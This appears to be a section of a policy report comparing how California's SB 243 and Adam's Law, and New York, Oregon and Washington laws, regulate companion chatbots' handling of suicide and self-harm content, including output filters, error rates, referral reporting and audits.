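An early draft of SB 243 required a protocol for addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm "expressed by a user", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)*. The final wording covers what the chatbot produces. Some later summaries, including Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*, still describe the older duty. An operator who relied on them might build an input filter and a crisis banner but overlook the rule about the chatbot's own replies.

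### What the duty means for a filter

#### Whether safety training is enough

SB 243 doesn't mention output filters or any other technique, so an operator can choose its method. Whether safety training alone would be enough is a matter of interpretation.

Training prevents harmful content, and a well-trained model can also refer users to a hotline. But the model doesn't count its referrals, so the operator needs at least one other program for the annual report. A text search for hotline numbers might be enough to count referrals that the chatbot writes itself, if those qualify as notifications.

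Training may also be too unreliable for the referral rule, which applies whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. In the Irvine study, two of the five chatbots never gave the numbers 988 or 911. A small company that builds on another developer's model can't inspect the training, so it would have little to publish about it. A separate check would give the company something specific to describe and test.

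An output filter blocks the delivery of a harmful reply that the model has already generated. Because the statute refers to production "to the user", blocking the reply before it appears should be enough to comply. If an application streams harmful text and then removes it, the content has already reached the user. An operator that wants to be safe under this wording would hold each chunk of text until the filter has checked it.

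#### Whether the law sets an error rate

The statute sets no minimum recall, maximum false alarm rate or required test. It requires maintaining a protocol, so a single harmful reply doesn't by itself prove a violation. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol that fails regularly isn't one "for preventing" such content, but the statute gives no failure rate at which that would be true. It also doesn't specify whether the $1,000 applies to each reply, each user or each day without a protocol.

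The nearest thing to a technical standard in the law is a requirement that operators use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This concerns users' thoughts, not the chatbot's replies, and Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. Operators therefore have a lot of leeway. For example, the recall of OpenAI's moderation service differed greatly between two of Nelson and colleagues' test sets, and an operator could cite either test as evidence.

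The annual count of referrals is a poor substitute for an error rate. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations in a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 1,500 of them:

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Correct referrals | 1,350 | 900 |
| Unneeded referrals | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Total reported to the state | about 2,350 | about 2,400 |
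| Conversations missed | 150 | 600 |

The second operator would report slightly more referrals despite missing four times as many conversations. The referral totals would not show whether either operator's chatbot had encouraged suicide.

A mid-2025 draft came closer to measuring chatbots' replies. It would have required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicidal thoughts or actions with a user, and to submit to independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The legislature dropped both requirements. The count would have been flawed, because a chatbot also brings up suicide when it asks a worried user about it directly.

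#### Whether supportive replies count as suicide content

SB 243 doesn't define "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Read literally, the phrase could include a message about grief or a question about whether the user is safe. The reporting rules are even broader because they refer to protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user".

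California's law makes more sense if its protocol is meant to prevent content that encourages suicide or explains how to do it, rather than every mention of suicide. The same law requires operators to refer users to suicide hotlines. But the statute doesn't state this limit, and it sets no penalty for blocking a good reply. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to set a low threshold for blocking replies and to send a fixed crisis message whenever the subject comes up, even though some users find such messages alienating.

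### Laws in other states

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, two months before California's. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm expressed by the user, and to refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define what counts as an expression of self-harm.

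A company could meet the detection part of this duty with an input filter like Sword Health's classifier, but not with a filter like Mila's, which reads only replies. The law has no separate rule on harmful replies, although "addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts presumably rules out encouraging them.

Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that cover both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

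| | User's messages | Chatbot's replies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; referral | No separate rule | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Referral when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm "content" | Private lawsuits |
| Oregon | Evidence-based detection; referral; further help if the user continues to express risk | Protocol that prevents content that "encourages" suicide or self-harm | Private lawsuits |
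| Washington | Reasonable methods of detection, including for eating disorders; referral | Reasonable measures against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm" | Attorney general and private lawsuits |

Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the maximum penalty under New York's law at $15,000 a day. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the two ways Washington's law can be enforced.

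Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) comes closest of these laws to specifying an output filter. It covers both encouragement and instructions, and it defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", which includes suicide. It does not restrict supportive replies. The operator must implement its protocol as well as maintain it, which makes a policy that exists only on paper harder to defend. A court would still have to decide which measures are "reasonable".

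Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires more than California's law after the first referral. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the companion must provide further help based on clinical best practice, so an operator couldn't just keep repeating the same hotline message. But Oregon defines companions more narrowly, as systems designed to simulate a relationship in part by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. This may exclude many general-purpose chatbots.

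The differences matter when a user who has shown no sign of risk asks a factual question and the chatbot explains a suicide method. Washington's wording clearly covers that reply. California's probably does too, because almost any reading of suicide content would include a method. Oregon's may not, since the reply gives instructions without encouragement. New York's detection duty doesn't apply because the user hasn't expressed suicidal thoughts.

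The earlier note asking a neighbour to take a dog is harder for all four. It neither encourages suicide nor describes a method, so the rules on replies would probably not cover it. The user's statement that this would be their last weekend alive should trigger a referral, but an operator could show the referral and still deliver the note.

### Adam's Law and the move towards testing

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Known as Adam's Law, it protects users under 18. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start on July 1. It replaces SB 243's special rules for minors and keeps that law's general duty to have a protocol.

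Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the law's protections for children to everyone. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), operators that allow child users must have a crisis protocol that reduces any material risk of the chatbot "generat[ing] a statement that promotes" suicide or self-harm. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or from discouraging a child from raising safety concerns with a suitable adult.

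If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It can notify the parent only if doing so wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm.

Two other provisions affect how a filter can work. By default, operators must turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for children, except for information needed for the child's safety. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warnings from one chat to another, seem to fit that exception. The law also forbids "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". A fallback message that invites a child to keep talking probably doesn't break this rule, particularly if it also suggests talking to a trusted adult, but a cautious company might remove the invitation.

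Adam's Law comes closer than SB 243 to setting a standard based on measurement. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, describe its test methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This last requirement is useful for suicide filters because GPT-5.1's rate of unsafe replies in the Ash study depended heavily on the choice of public test.

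Independent auditors must document how the operator tested its safeguards. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that date. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The law sets no pass mark, so a recall of 60% in an audit would not in itself be a violation.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of the main safety duties.

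### Arguments over the two laws

Supporters of SB 243 argued that companion chatbots can draw in isolated young people and reinforce dangerous thoughts, and that companies should be accountable for their chatbots. TechNet replied that private lawsuits would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a notice. It preferred enforcement by the attorney general alone. The concern about trivial faults applies more to missing notices than to replies that encourage suicide.

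By contrast, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support because it thought the bill had become too weak. After the legislature removed the independent audits and delayed the reports until 2027, the group warned that the bill would give users "a false sense of protection". For output filters, this is the stronger criticism, because people outside the company can't tell from a published protocol how many harmful replies get through.

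A stricter companion bill, AB 1064, would have barred operators from offering children a chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025. If read strictly, its standard might have barred operators from offering children almost every chatbot built on a language model, because no filter described here catches every harmful reply.

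Adam's Law had broad political support, and the Senate voted 39–0 for an earlier version. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from an industry coalition, called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless it was amended. The coalition considered the bill's requirements too prescriptive, and another group argued that startups would bear disproportionate costs. Some child-safety groups wanted a stronger bill.

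The final law lets outsiders learn less about filters than the June 2026 draft would have. The draft called for annual audits and a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data. The final law requires audits only every two years and doesn't give researchers that access. Operators must publish a high-level summary of each audit, but any full report the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

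It is unclear whether any court has ruled on SB 243's protocol requirement. Adam Raine died before the law took effect, and his parents' case against OpenAI relies on other claims, including product liability. SB 243 does not bar such claims, so an operator that meets the protocol requirement can still be sued over replies its filter missed.
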